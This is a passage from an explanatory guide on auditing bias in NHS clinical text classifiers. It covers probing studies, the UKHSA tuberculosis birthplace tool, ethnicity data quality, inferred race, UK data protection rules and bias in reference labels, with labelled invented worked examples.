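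A model can also learn to associate groups with good or bad qualities. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (2026) describes an audit with 1.9 billion data points, in which models favoured Western and wealthier countries. Further training to follow instructions reduced the bias, but larger models showed more of it, so a health body cannot assume that upgrading to a larger model will reduce bias.

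### The ClinicalBERT audit

In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested the common claim that a biased model simply reflects biased training data. ClinicalBERT is a small language model trained on notes from a Boston hospital. Researchers can obtain these notes, so Soetan could compare the model's associations with those in the notes.

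Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted a description of the patient, such as "Black female", and hid another word. ClinicalBERT then gave the probability that a particular word, such as "agitated" or "refused", filled the gap. For words about behaviour and cooperation, the bias score was:

log P(word, given the group's description) − log P(word, given "white male")

A negative score means that the model gives the word a lower probability for that group than for white men in the same sentence. For words about who takes decisions, such as "requested" and "agreed", Soetan compared the probabilities directly. Finally, Soetan counted how often the same words appeared in the notes about each racial group. If the model gave a word a lower probability for a group but the word appeared more often in that group's notes, or the reverse, Soetan recorded a contradiction.

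Of 32 statistically significant associations, 21 (65.6%) contradicted the notes, including 12 of the 15 concerning Black patients. "Refused" appeared in the notes about twice as often for Black patients as for white patients, yet the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

Soetan concludes that the model itself generates most of the bias, but the evidence for this is weak. The version of ClinicalBERT that Soetan audited started from BioBERT, a model trained on biomedical research articles, and was then trained on hospital notes (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019, *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*). An association that contradicts the notes could have come from those articles, or from the general text used before them.

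The word counts also look small. Soetan's rates for Black patients are all multiples of one occurrence in 13,000 words, which suggests a sample of about that size. If so, "agitated" appeared six times, and one occurrence fewer would have turned two contradictions into agreements. If the model's associations had no connection with the notes, about half would contradict them by chance. Treating each association as an independent coin toss, at least 21 of the 32 would do so about one time in 18. Soetan's tables also list only 17 of the 32 associations.

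Other experiments show that training text does matter. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) took a model trained on scientific papers and trained it further on notes from the same hospital. Before this further training, the model's probabilities for male and female words differed significantly in two of eight medical topics; afterwards, they differed in seven. The model had also shifted towards male words, matching the majority of patients for most of those topics. Hypertension is about equally common in men and women, but the notes mentioned it more often for men, and the model learned this imbalance.

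A model's design can also affect bias. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, trained three designs of model on each of three collections of text, all the same size. When the nine models completed sentences about people, the tone varied by ethnic group, and the pattern depended on both the training text and the design.

Training data is one of several causes of bias. Balancing the local training set is useful but cannot rule out bias, because that set is usually the last and smallest part of the data the model learned from.

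### From an association to a wrong label

Probing measures probabilities inside a model. It cannot measure a finished classifier's miss rate for any group, because the prompt, further training, threshold and other software all affect whether an association in the model changes a label.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured associations and decisions separately in eight recent models. When asked to guess a person's education from a Chilean surname alone, seven of the models rated upper-class surnames significantly higher than common ones, with a gap of 62 percentage points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored applicants with identical qualifications but different surnames for jobs, academic places, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini's scores barely changed, and five of the eight models met a preset standard for having no difference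 of practical size. The strength of the association did not reliably predict the effect on decisions (r = 0.201), although a correlation across only eight models is very imprecise.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found nearly the opposite. Their models had to decide which of two workers "he" or "she" referred to. The gender bias for each occupation before prompting correlated at 0.94 or more with the bias afterwards. But the amount of bias depended on the sentence's grammar. For Llama 3 8B with prompting, the average gap between "he" and "she" was 49 percentage points when the grammar didn't determine which worker the pronoun referred to, and 7 when it did.

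These results are compatible if associations matter most when the text gives little evidence, which seems likely. The job applicants had clear qualifications, whereas the ambiguous sentences left only associations to rely on. An auditor should therefore include plenty of vague and borderline texts in the test set.

If a probe finds no bias, that is only weak evidence that the model is unbiased. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), probes that detected bias perfectly in artificial sentence pairs scored only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text (0.5 is no better than guessing).

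### Local training data

Fine-tuning adds the risk that the training data include too few examples from a group. The training set for PATCHS had about 40,000 messages. If a group sent 1% of them and 6.5% of its messages were urgent, the set would include only about 26 urgent messages from that group.

Zhang and colleagues also built 57 finished classifiers that predicted death in hospital or identified diseases from the notes. In 13 of them, the share of true cases caught differed significantly between men and women, and eight of the 13 did better for men. Chance alone would produce about three such gaps in 57 tests. Seven classifiers differed by language, and five of those did better for the minority who did not speak English.

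The researchers then tried to remove information about patients' gender from the underlying model, using a training method that penalised the model for retaining it. The number of classifiers with a gap in cases caught fell only from 13 to nine, and the number with a gap in false alarms stayed at 20. A supplier's statement that the tool "does not know" a patient's sex is therefore weak evidence that it works equally well for both sexes.

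### The prompt and its examples

A prompt can cause unequal errors if its definitions or examples fit some patients better than others. If every example of breathlessness is in fluent English, the model has no guidance on a message such as "breath not coming inside" and may misclassify it. Prompts for smaller models need particular care, because Harris and colleagues noticed that these models were more sensitive to exact wording.

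Better examples may reduce bias, but not reliably. Sivakumar and colleagues varied the number of examples, the occupations in them and whether the examples matched or reversed gender stereotypes. Some of these changes reduced the bias, but the same occupations tended to remain biased in the same direction.

### The software around the model

Keyword filters are easy to overlook because the texts they remove are never labelled. The restaurant reviews in the stomach-illness test had all passed such a filter, so the test excluded cases that diners described in other words. If a clinic filtered messages in the same way, it could remove those from patients who use slang or translate literally from another language before the classifier ran.

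Length limits can have subtler effects. The BERT models that Zhang and colleagues used accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the researchers split long notes into pieces, scored each piece and combined the scores:

combined score = (highest score + average score × n/c) ÷ (1 + n/c)

Here n is the number of pieces and c is a constant the researchers tuned for each task. Suppose c is 2, one piece contains an alarming passage and scores 0.9, and every other piece scores 0.1. A record of two pieces scores 0.70, but a record of ten pieces scores 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the short record and misses the long one, although both contain the same passage. Older and disabled patients often have longer records, so the classifier could miss more cases among them even if it scores every passage equally well.

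Thresholds tend to suit whichever group supplies most of the data. Zhang and colleagues took the common approach of choosing the threshold that gave the best overall result on a validation set, and about 81% of their patients were white. If true cases in a smaller group generally score a little lower, the classifier can miss a large share of them without much effect on the overall result.

The script that reads the model's answer can fail too. On a task with news headlines, Flan-T5-xxl scored 0.44, while every other open-weight model scored at least 0.90. Harris and colleagues found that the low score was mostly due to answers in the wrong data format, rather than misunderstood headlines. Such failures become an equality problem if they are more common for some patients, for instance because accented letters or apostrophes in their messages break the script.

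Software that relies on a lookup table inherits any gaps left by the people who compiled the table. In *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which place-name software and gazetteers (lists of places with their locations) worked better for wealthier and English-speaking countries. Their own system, built on language models, was more accurate and more even across regions than the older tools, but it still searched a gazetteer, GeoNames, and so inherited its gaps.

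### The people at both ends

Staff affect the result before the classifier runs, because they write many of the texts it labels. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) cites research showing that clinicians often put stigmatising language into records without meaning to. A note that a patient "claims" to be in pain could influence the classifier's label even if the note never mentions race.

The map should also show which records a person reviews, whether that person sees the classifier's answer first, and whether they have enough information to correct it.

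### Following a birthplace through the tuberculosis tool

The NHS in England offers some recent migrants a test for latent tuberculosis, an infection without symptoms that can later become active disease. Invitations depend on country of birth, along with age, time since arrival and medical history. When patients register with a GP, they give their place of birth in up to 22 characters. In September 2025, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published a description of the tool that converts these entries into countries, and it may have changed the tool since.

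Keyword matching finds the country in more than 95% of records, so most entries never reach a language model. The rest come to about 10,000 different entries a quarter, including misspellings, alternative country names, towns and villages.

Two models, Llama-3.3 and Stable-Beluga-2, each receive only the patient's entry and a prompt with a few worked examples, and return a country or "unknown". A program called country converter puts each answer into a standard form and searches the original entry for a country name. Staff review the record if either model returned "unknown", if the models chose different countries, or if the program found a different country in the original entry. Otherwise the tool's answer stands, apart from a sample check of each batch.

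"Nigeri" could be a misspelling of Nigeria or Niger. If both models return Nigeria but the program finds "Niger" in the entry, the record goes to a person because of the conflict. The safeguard works, though the reviewer may be unable to tell which country the patient meant.

"Santiago" is riskier because it is the capital of Chile but also a city in the Philippines, where tuberculosis is far more common. If both models return Chile for a patient from the Philippine city, their answers agree and the entry has no country name that would expose the error. The patient would be recorded as born in Chile and might not get an invitation. Such overlaps are common. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) counts 8,745 names shared by more than one place in a list of 51,249, or 17.1%. Using a second model catches only errors that the two models do not share, and they may well share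 some, since Stable-Beluga-2 is based on Llama 2, an older model from the company that made the other model.

The form can introduce errors. If it cuts off entries after 22 characters, "Democratic Republic of the Congo" becomes "Democratic Republic of", and neither the models nor the staff can identify the country with confidence.

Some mistakes have no effect on care. UKHSA gives the example of Punjab, which lies partly in India and partly in Pakistan. Both countries have high rates of tuberculosis, so choosing the wrong one often does not change whether the patient is invited. An audit should therefore separately count errors that move a patient from a high-risk country to a low-risk one.

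### What a score of 0.92 can hide

On the hard entries, Llama-3.3 achieved a micro-F1 of 0.92 and Stable-Beluga-2 achieved 0.86. F1 combines precision, which is another name for positive predictive value, with recall, the share of true cases caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Micro-F1 and macro-F1 are two common ways to summarise a classifier's performance across many labels, such as countries, in one figure. Micro-F1 pools all the records, so a country with 500 records counts 50 times as much as one with ten. When each record has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy. Macro-F1 averages the separate F1 scores for each country, so every country counts equally.

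The following invented result for 6,400 entries, the number UKHSA used for testing, shows how much this can matter:

| | Entries | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 common countries, 300 entries each | 6,000 | 5,760 | 96% |
| 40 rare countries, 10 entries each | 400 | 128 | 32% |
| **All entries** | **6,400** | **5,888** | **92%** |

The micro-F1 is 0.92, although the tool gets most entries wrong for two-thirds of the countries. If every country counts equally, the average share correct is only 53%. Macro-F1 would also be low, though its exact value depends on which wrong countries the tool assigned. An auditor could tell from a macro score that something was wrong, but would need a breakdown by country to see which countries were affected.

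Real tests can hide failures in this way. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, models did worst on material about Africa and Asia, but that material contributed little to the overall score. It is also hard to predict which regions a model will do worse on. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports weaker results for Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than for New York, but in *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), Llama3-70B, an older relative of UKHSA's main model, did best on questions involving African countries.

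### What the public record leaves open

UKHSA expects the tool to change the country on fewer than 0.5% of all records. About 5% of records need the tool, and in more than 90% of those cases its output either matches the staff's choice or is "unknown". The 0.5% figure is a fair measure of the tool's overall effect, but the risk falls mainly on people whose entries are hard to match. Someone who writes "France" faces almost no risk, while up to one in ten people with hard-to-match entries could get a different country from the one staff would have chosen.

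The public record lists the data's sensitive attributes as "None" and its representativeness as "N/A". UKHSA explains that a place name alone does not identify anyone, which addresses data protection but not bias. Country of birth is a close proxy for national origins, which the law counts as part of race. The record does not break down errors by country or show whether "unknown" is more common for some countries than for others.

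Two further details limit what we can conclude from the published scores. Harris and colleagues measured them using prompts without worked examples, but the tool's prompt includes some, so the tool may do better. UKHSA also removed duplicate entries, so a misspelling used by one patient counts as much as a town name used by 200.

None of this is evidence that the tool is biased. It may well treat people from poorer countries more fairly than a gazetteer would, and UKHSA may hold an unpublished breakdown. Harris and colleagues recommend checking whether errors differ between groups and call for further research on bias. UKHSA could do much of that work with the data it already has. Staff assigned countries to the 6,400 test entries, so an analyst could count errors and "unknown" answers by country, or by region where numbers are small.

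## Obtaining data on patients' protected characteristics

To compare errors between groups, an auditor needs to know which group each patient belongs to, but this information is seldom in the text. Someone who writes to a GP about chest pain may mention being 70 but is unlikely to mention being Sikh or having dyslexia. The auditor can link each text to the patient's record, ask the patient, or infer the group from other information, such as the patient's name.

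### Linking texts to patient records

Linkage relies on an identifier, usually the NHS number, that appears with the text and in the patient's record. An analyst inside the health body uses it to match the text to the record and copies across the characteristics the audit needs. Before passing the data on, the analyst turns dates of birth into age bands and replaces the NHS number with a study number. Linkage costs little, works for old messages as well as new ones, and does not depend on patients replying to a survey.

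The analyst has to link the texts to patient records before anonymising them, because linking them afterwards is usually impossible. A university that receives anonymised messages can compare patients only by the characteristics already attached to the messages. The analyst should use each record as it stood when the patient wrote, since age, pregnancy and disability change. The analyst should also count the texts that match no record, because they may come disproportionately from people who have just arrived in the country or have no fixed address.

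Getting permission to link data can be the biggest obstacle. In 2026, *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* built models to find conditions common in frail older people. The organisations in charge of the data would not let the researchers link documents to patient identifiers, because doing so might reveal who the patients were. The researchers therefore could not compare the models' performance across demographic groups, although they listed several groups they were concerned about, including people who need an interpreter and people in care homes. A health body should settle whether such linkage will be allowed before it commissions an audit.

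### Asking patients

People can report their own ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation more accurately than any database records them, so researchers generally judge other methods against self-report. Self-report may also be the only practical source of data on characteristics that NHS staff rarely record.

The main drawback is that many people do not reply. Patients who find forms difficult or distrust the service may be the least likely to answer, and a classifier may also be more likely to misread their messages. A random sample may also include too few urgent messages to compare groups. If 6.5% of messages are urgent, replies from 2,000 randomly chosen senders will cover only about 130 urgent messages across all ethnic groups. It is more efficient to ask everyone whose message staff judged urgent, plus a random sample of the rest.

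The EHRC's 2024 guidance, *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection*, advises public bodies that ask about protected characteristics to explain how they will use the answers, use them only for that purpose, and say whether answering is optional. A practice could ask these questions after patients have sent their message, so that they don't worry that their answers will affect their place in the queue.

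Asking people can also reveal groups the auditor had not thought of. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI. Of these, 67% compared the sexes, 64% compared racial or ethnic groups and 36% compared ages. The categories included handedness but not disability. The researchers also asked patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford's hospitals who might be harmed by three AI tools. The interviews produced 11 groups, mostly defined by social circumstances or medical conditions. An auditor could ask a few receptionists and interpreters the same question in an afternoon.

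### What NHS records hold

The quality of NHS data varies greatly between characteristics.

| Characteristic | What an analyst can usually find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Date of birth for almost everyone | Very few gaps |
| Sex | An entry for almost everyone | May differ from sex as the Equality Act defines it |
| Race | An ethnic category for most people | Missing and conflicting entries; poor accuracy for some small groups |
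| Disability | Diagnoses and some communication needs | No single entry shows who meets the legal definition |
| Pregnancy and maternity | Clinical codes and maternity records | Dates have to match the date of the text |
| Religion or belief | Occasional entries, for example from a hospital stay | Usually too sparse to compare error rates |
| Sexual orientation | Entries mainly from services that ask about it | Usually too sparse to compare error rates |
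| Gender reassignment | Occasional clinical codes | Very sparse, and disclosure can be a criminal offence |

Age and sex data were nearly complete in the largest study of English ethnicity records. *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* (Pineda-Moncusí, Allery and colleagues, 2024) examined GP data on 61.8 million people and excluded only 403 for an impossible age or a missing sex.

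Disability takes more work to identify, because a diagnosis such as arthritis does not show whether the condition limits someone's daily life, which is what the legal definition depends on. It is often more useful to pick conditions that could change how a person writes, such as aphasia, dementia or a learning disability, and compare patients who have each condition with patients who do not. The NHS's Accessible Information Standard requires services to record disabled patients' communication needs, so an analyst can also look for those entries, though services do not always make them.

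Error rates based on sparse entries for religion or sexual orientation can mislead. If only one patient in 20 has an entry, those patients probably attended a particular clinic or felt comfortable answering, and the classifier's errors for them may differ from its errors for others in the group. Gender reassignment needs special care because section 22 of the Gender Recognition Act 2004 makes it an offence, with some exceptions, to disclose a person's gender recognition certificate or application after learning of it in an official capacity. An auditor may reasonably decide not to calculate error rates for these characteristics, and should say so. A counterfactual test is still possible because the tester writes the patient's identity into the text.

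### Missing and conflicting ethnicity records

In the study by Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues, about 17% of people had no ethnicity in their GP record. Adding hospital records reduced this to 6.1%, which includes people who had declined to answer. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording in NHS primary care*, a study of more than 25 million patients, similarly found that GP records held an ethnicity for 78.2% of them and that adding hospital data raised this to 92.5%. An auditor who has only GP records should therefore ask for hospital data before trying more elaborate methods.

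Ethnicity is missing from some groups' records more often than from others'. The counts in the larger study show that, even with hospital data, it was missing for 9.4% of people aged 18 to 29 but 3.3% of those aged 80 to 89. It was missing for 7.1% of males, 5.0% of females and 2.6% of people with diabetes. People in the most deprived tenth of areas had fewer gaps (4.9%) than people in the least deprived tenth (6.8%). The researchers suggest that many people without an entry are healthy and seldom see a doctor, so there have been few chances to ask them.

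Other patients have conflicting ethnicity entries. Among people with both GP and hospital data, 38% had entries that disagreed, or 19% after the researchers excluded "not stated". Many conflicts are mild, such as "African" in one place and "Any other Black background" in another. Others are harder to resolve, such as "Indian" in one place and "British", which is a White category on the NHS list, in another. Some of these patients may have been giving their nationality when they answered "British".

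When a patient's records contain conflicting entries for a protected characteristic, the auditor needs a rule for choosing between them. Taking the most recent entry picks up newer categories, while taking the most frequent one reduces the effect of a single typing mistake. Neither rule is clearly better, so the auditor should calculate the error rates both ways and report any result that changes.

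A patient's ethnicity may be recorded but wrong. For each ethnic category in NHS sources, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) checked how many of the people recorded in it had chosen the same category in the 2021 census. Agreement exceeded 95% for White British, 92% for Bangladeshi, 86% for Pakistani, 82% for Indian and 79% for Chinese. In *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*, Razieh, Powell and colleagues (2025) later linked 43.5 million people in the GP dataset to the census and again found the highest agreement for White British and Bangladeshi people.

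Fewer than 7% of people recorded as Gypsy or Irish Traveller in their GP record had given the same answer in the census. Some may have preferred not to disclose it on a census form, so the GP entry is not necessarily wrong. Even so, a miss rate calculated for this group from GP records could be based mostly on people who do not belong to it. Hospital records cannot identify the group, because their categories date from the 2001 census and include neither Gypsy or Irish Traveller nor Arab.

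### What merging groups conceals

GP systems offer 489 codes for ethnicity, of which Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues found 255 in use. The NHS maps these codes to fewer than 20 categories, and analysts often reduce those to five or six. Merging categories gives each group enough patients to analyse and removes conflicts between labels such as "African" and "Any other Black background", but it can also hide differences between the merged groups. If a classifier misses 5% of 300 urgent messages from Indian patients and 20% of 100 from Bangladeshi patients, the combined miss rate for "Asian" patients is just under 9%, less than half the rate for Bangladeshi patients. Since the NHS records Bangladeshi ethnicity fairly accurately, the only good reason to merge that category with others is a shortage of patients.

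The "Other" category is worse, because its members may have nothing in common. In NHS England's research data, the researchers found Chinese people and Gypsy or Irish Travellers grouped together under "Other", following the 2001 census. Newer censuses class Chinese people as Asian and Gypsy or Irish Travellers as White. Two auditors using different census groupings could therefore report different results for "Asian" patients from identical data. Mahamadou and colleagues cite research in which small changes to definitions doubled the measured disparity.

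The auditor should keep the most detailed code available, merge codes only for the analysis, and publish a list of which codes went into which group. The auditor should also check the NHS's own mapping, because Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues could not trace any documentation for it and found, for example, that it put "Asian and Chinese" under "Any other ethnic group".

### How a gap can hide among patients with no recorded ethnicity

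Many analysts simply drop patients whose ethnicity is missing. The following invented figures for 1,200 urgent messages show the danger:

| Recorded ethnicity | Urgent messages | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Black | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% |

An auditor who drops the last row, which covers patients with no ethnicity entry, will report identical miss rates for Black and White patients. But suppose 60 of those 100 patients are Black and the other 40 are White, and that 18 of the group's 20 missed messages came from the Black patients. The classifier then misses 23 of 160 urgent messages from Black patients, or 14.4%, against 52 of 1,040 from White patients, or 5%. This could easily happen if patients who registered recently have no ethnicity entry yet and are less fluent in English.

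The remedy is to report "no recorded ethnicity" as a separate group. A miss rate of 20% in that group would prompt someone to read the 20 missed messages and, where possible, ask those patients their ethnicity. The auditor can also calculate the highest and lowest miss rates that Black patients could have once the unrecorded patients are counted. Their miss rate would be 20.8% if all 20 missed messages and none of the 80 correctly flagged ones came from Black patients, and 2.8% if the reverse were true. That range is too wide for the auditor to claim that the two groups fare equally.

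*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a supplier's audit of its own software, which helps decide whether American health insurers approve a treatment in advance. The main analysis coded missing details as "Unknown", and a second analysis left those patients out. The conclusions did not change, but some estimates for race became very imprecise. One adjusted difference in error rates was 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from 12.7 points in one direction to 4.2 in the other, so the result is compatible with a large gap or with none.

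An audit's recommendation can change between runs even when no demographic data is missing. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared methods of reducing bias in models trained on American census survey data. Hiding some or all of the group labels from these methods changed which method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with every label present changed it in 53.8%. An auditor should therefore rerun the analysis unchanged before concluding that missing labels altered a recommendation. Tomar always used complete labels to measure the errors, so the study does not show that missing labels are harmless when measuring a gap between groups.

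### How wrong group labels blur a real gap

Incorrect labels mix the groups together. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of urgent messages from group A and 20% from group B. The labels wrongly place 100 of group A's 2,000 messages in group B, and 60 of group B's 200 in group A. If the mislabelled messages resemble the rest of their true group, the result is:

| | Urgent messages | Missed | Miss rate |
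|---|---|---|---|
| Truly group A | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% |
| Truly group B | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| Labelled group A | 1,960 | 107 | 5.5% |
| Labelled group B | 240 | 33 | 13.8% |

Even with 93% of the labels correct, the measured gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to about eight. Labelling errors distort the smaller group's results more, because if even a small share of a large majority is mislabelled, those people can make up much of the group recorded as the minority. The overall accuracy of group labels is therefore a poor guide to whether they are good enough for an audit.

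### Inferring ethnicity from names and addresses

When nobody has recorded race, American regulators and companies often estimate it from surname and address. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the two:

P(group, given surname and area) = P(group, given surname) × P(area, given group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

For example, if 60% of people with a surname are white and 40% are Black, and a district contains one in 10,000 of the country's white people and six in 10,000 of its Black people, the products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The method therefore estimates an 80% chance (2.4 out of 3) that someone with that surname in that district is Black.

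Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race. This version classified 81% of them correctly but labelled about a third of Black voters as white. They then compared average car insurance prices for drivers of the same age and sex in each voter's postal district. The gap between Black and white voters was 29% larger with inferred race than with stated race, although mixing of the kind shown in the table would by itself have shrunk it by more than a third. The method was more likely to label people Black if they lived in heavily Black districts, and prices also depended on the district.

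Inferred ethnicity can therefore exaggerate a gap as well as hide one. The same could happen with a triage tool if postcode affects both the inferred ethnicity and how people write, for instance because schooling differs between areas.

The British Columbia Cancer Registry uses two fine-tuned language models to identify pathology reports that describe a tumour it must record. In *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models*, Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2024) had data on patients' sex but not their ethnicity, so they estimated ethnicity from names alone, using ethnicolr, a program trained on the American census, Florida voter records and Wikipedia. Together, the models caught 98% of reportable tumours in both White and non-White patients, and correctly rejected 91% of the other reports for White patients and 92% for non-White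 patients. They also performed similarly for women and men.

The researchers described this as a starting point and warned that the program had many underlying biases and assumptions. The program produced an ethnicity for only 11,576 of the 30,400 test reports, so the comparison left out 62% of them. It classed 11% of those patients as non-White, whereas about a third of the province's population belonged to a visible minority in the 2021 Canadian census. Cancer patients are older than average, which may explain part of the difference, but the program may also have classed many non-White patients as White or given them no ethnicity. The non-White group also combines Chinese, South Asian, Black and Indigenous patients. In addition, a figure rounded to 98% could mean a miss rate from 1.5% to 2.5%. The study offers some evidence against a large gap between the two inferred groups, but very little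 about any particular ethnic group.

### Predicting race from clinical notes

Researchers in Toronto tried to infer patients' race from clinicians' notes. University Health Network, a hospital group that took part, summarises their 2026 study in *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*. The team compared several language models with a hierarchical network, which processes a record in layers instead of as one long stream of text. The hierarchical network was more accurate and fairer across groups. Adding fairness rules during training reduced bias in some models but made others less accurate. Many of the remaining disparities were connected with how clinicians wrote their notes.

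In a post titled *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, the Toronto researchers acknowledge the main objection to assigning race by algorithm, which is that race is a social category and the practice may reinforce the idea that it is a biological fact, an idea medicine has misused before. They went ahead because ignoring race would leave inequalities unmeasured. This argument is serious where old notes are the only evidence, but weaker in England, where health bodies have an ethnicity recorded for more than nine in ten patients and can ask many of the others.

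Using a model to infer race from patients' notes creates a further problem for bias audits, because the classifier under audit may use the same notes. If both are more accurate on long, detailed notes, the classifier will make fewer errors for patients whose race the model identifies correctly. The audit would then underestimate the classifier's error rate for a racial group. An auditor who has to infer ethnicity should use information the classifier never receives, check the method against patients who have stated their ethnicity, and report how often it was wrong for each group.

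### Data protection rules for a bias check

Equality law gives a health body reasons to analyse patients' characteristics, but data protection law sets the conditions for doing so. Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law. For an NHS body, this will often be that it is carrying out a task in the public interest. "Special category" data, which include ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and health, also need a condition from Article 9. Age and sex are not special category data, but a patient's message to a GP is health data, so even an audit that compares only age groups will normally need an Article 9 condition for the messages.

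The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, states in its guidance *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* that no Article 9 condition deals specifically with testing AI for discrimination, so the right condition depends on the circumstances. A university might rely on the condition for research and statistics. For a health body's own audit, the closest fit is often the equality-monitoring condition in paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018. It allows a body to use data on ethnicity, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation where this is necessary to check whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment.

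The body cannot use the equality-monitoring condition to make decisions about a particular patient. If an audit finds that the classifier misses more emergencies among Bangladeshi patients, for example, the body would need a different condition to start giving the classifier each patient's ethnicity. The equality-monitoring condition also does not cover work that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and the body must stop using a person's data for this purpose if they object in writing. In almost all cases, the body also needs a written policy document explaining how it will comply.

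These rules also apply to inferred data. The ICO treats data as special category if someone sets out to infer ethnicity from it, even when the guess is wrong, and the EHRC says that using proxies to deduce such data will usually require an Article 9 condition. The EHRC gives the example of the Dutch tax authorities, which treated surnames ending in "-ic" and donations to a mosque as signs of possible fraud. The authorities were making decisions about individuals, not conducting an audit, but the example helps explain why patients may object to a health service guessing their background from their name.

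The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025, and the ICO confirms that all its data protection provisions are now in force. The Act did not create an Article 9 condition for bias testing. Its most useful change for auditors is a new Article 8A on reusing data, since patients gave their details in order to receive care. Article 8A lists purposes that count as compatible with the original one, including research, statistics, and ensuring that the use of personal data follows the data protection principles. Fairness is one of those principles, and the ICO regards unjust discrimination as a breach of it, so a bias audit appears to qualify. The body still needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition, and stricter rules apply to data it originally collected by consent.

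The Act also relaxed the rules on decisions made entirely by computer, but kept tighter limits on significant decisions that use special category data. An audit does not normally fall under those rules, because it is not used to make decisions about individual patients.

Medical confidentiality is a separate obligation. If outside auditors need identifiable records in England or Wales and cannot get consent, they may need approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006. They apply through the Confidentiality Advisory Group, and the process can take months. Approval is often unnecessary if the health body's own analysts link the records and release only anonymous data, provided they check that no one can recognise a patient from the message itself. In a small town, a person's age band, ethnicity and rare illness may be enough to identify them without a name.

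## Checking the reference labels for bias

An auditor finds a classifier's errors by comparing its labels with reference labels. If the reference labels are wrong more often for one group of patients than for another, the comparison between those groups is unfair. This can happen in three ways. Annotators, the people who assign the labels, may judge the same words differently depending on who they think the patient is. Staff may have written less about some patients, or described them differently. Or the label may measure something other than what the health body wants to know, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient is.

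### How wrong labels hide misses and create false alarms

Suppose a group of patients sends 2,000 messages, of which 125 are truly urgent. The annotators recognise 100 and label the other 25 routine, perhaps because those patients describe their symptoms in unfamiliar phrases. Classifier A flags the same 100 urgent messages. Classifier B flags those 100 and 20 of the 25 that the annotators missed. Each classifier also flags 100 messages that are truly routine.

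| | A, as measured | A, in truth | B, as measured | B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity (share of urgent messages caught)** | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 125 (80%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 120 of 125 (96%) |
| **False alarm rate** | 100 of 1,900 (5.3%) | 100 of 1,875 (5.3%) | 120 of 1,900 (6.3%) | 100 of 1,875 (5.3%) |
| **Positive predictive value** | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 220 (45%) | 120 of 220 (55%) |

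Classifier A misses 25 urgent messages, while classifier B misses only five. An auditor who trusted these labels would still prefer A, because they would count the 20 extra urgent messages that B finds as false alarms.

Wrong labels can also reverse a comparison between groups. If the annotators recognise every urgent message from a second group and classifier A catches 92% of them, A will appear in the audit to work worse for the second group (92% against 100%), when it actually works worse for the first (80% against 92%).

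Fine-tuned classifiers could easily end up like classifier A. For example, the training labels and reference labels for PATCHS both came from flags set by practice staff. If staff tended to overlook certain urgent messages, the tool could have learned to overlook them too. There is no evidence that this happened, but a high score on held-back messages cannot rule it out, because staff also labelled those messages.

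### Annotators who judge groups differently

The best evidence that a patient's identity affects clinical judgement comes from studies of pain. In eight of the nine studies reviewed in *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain*, the patient's gender influenced how students perceived the pain. Two found that students gave women lower pain ratings than men in otherwise identical cases. Another review, *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management*, reports that qualified staff tended to see women's pain as less credible and less urgent, although one study found that they believed women who reported more pain. Most of the student studies used simulated patients rather than written messages, but an annotator deciding whether "I can't bear this pain" is urgent makes much the same judgement.

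Reference labels taken from decisions made during care can contain the same bias as those decisions. An auditor who scores a classifier against recorded diagnoses counts it as correct when it repeats a wrong one. HealTAC's *Book of Abstracts* (2026), from a British conference on health text analysis, describes a King's College London project on mental health notes. The researchers cite studies from the United States and Britain in which Black patients were disproportionately diagnosed with psychotic disorders, even when their mood symptoms were comparable to those of white patients. They plan to check whether some groups in south London are more likely to receive such diagnoses after accounting for recorded symptoms.

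### Records that describe groups differently

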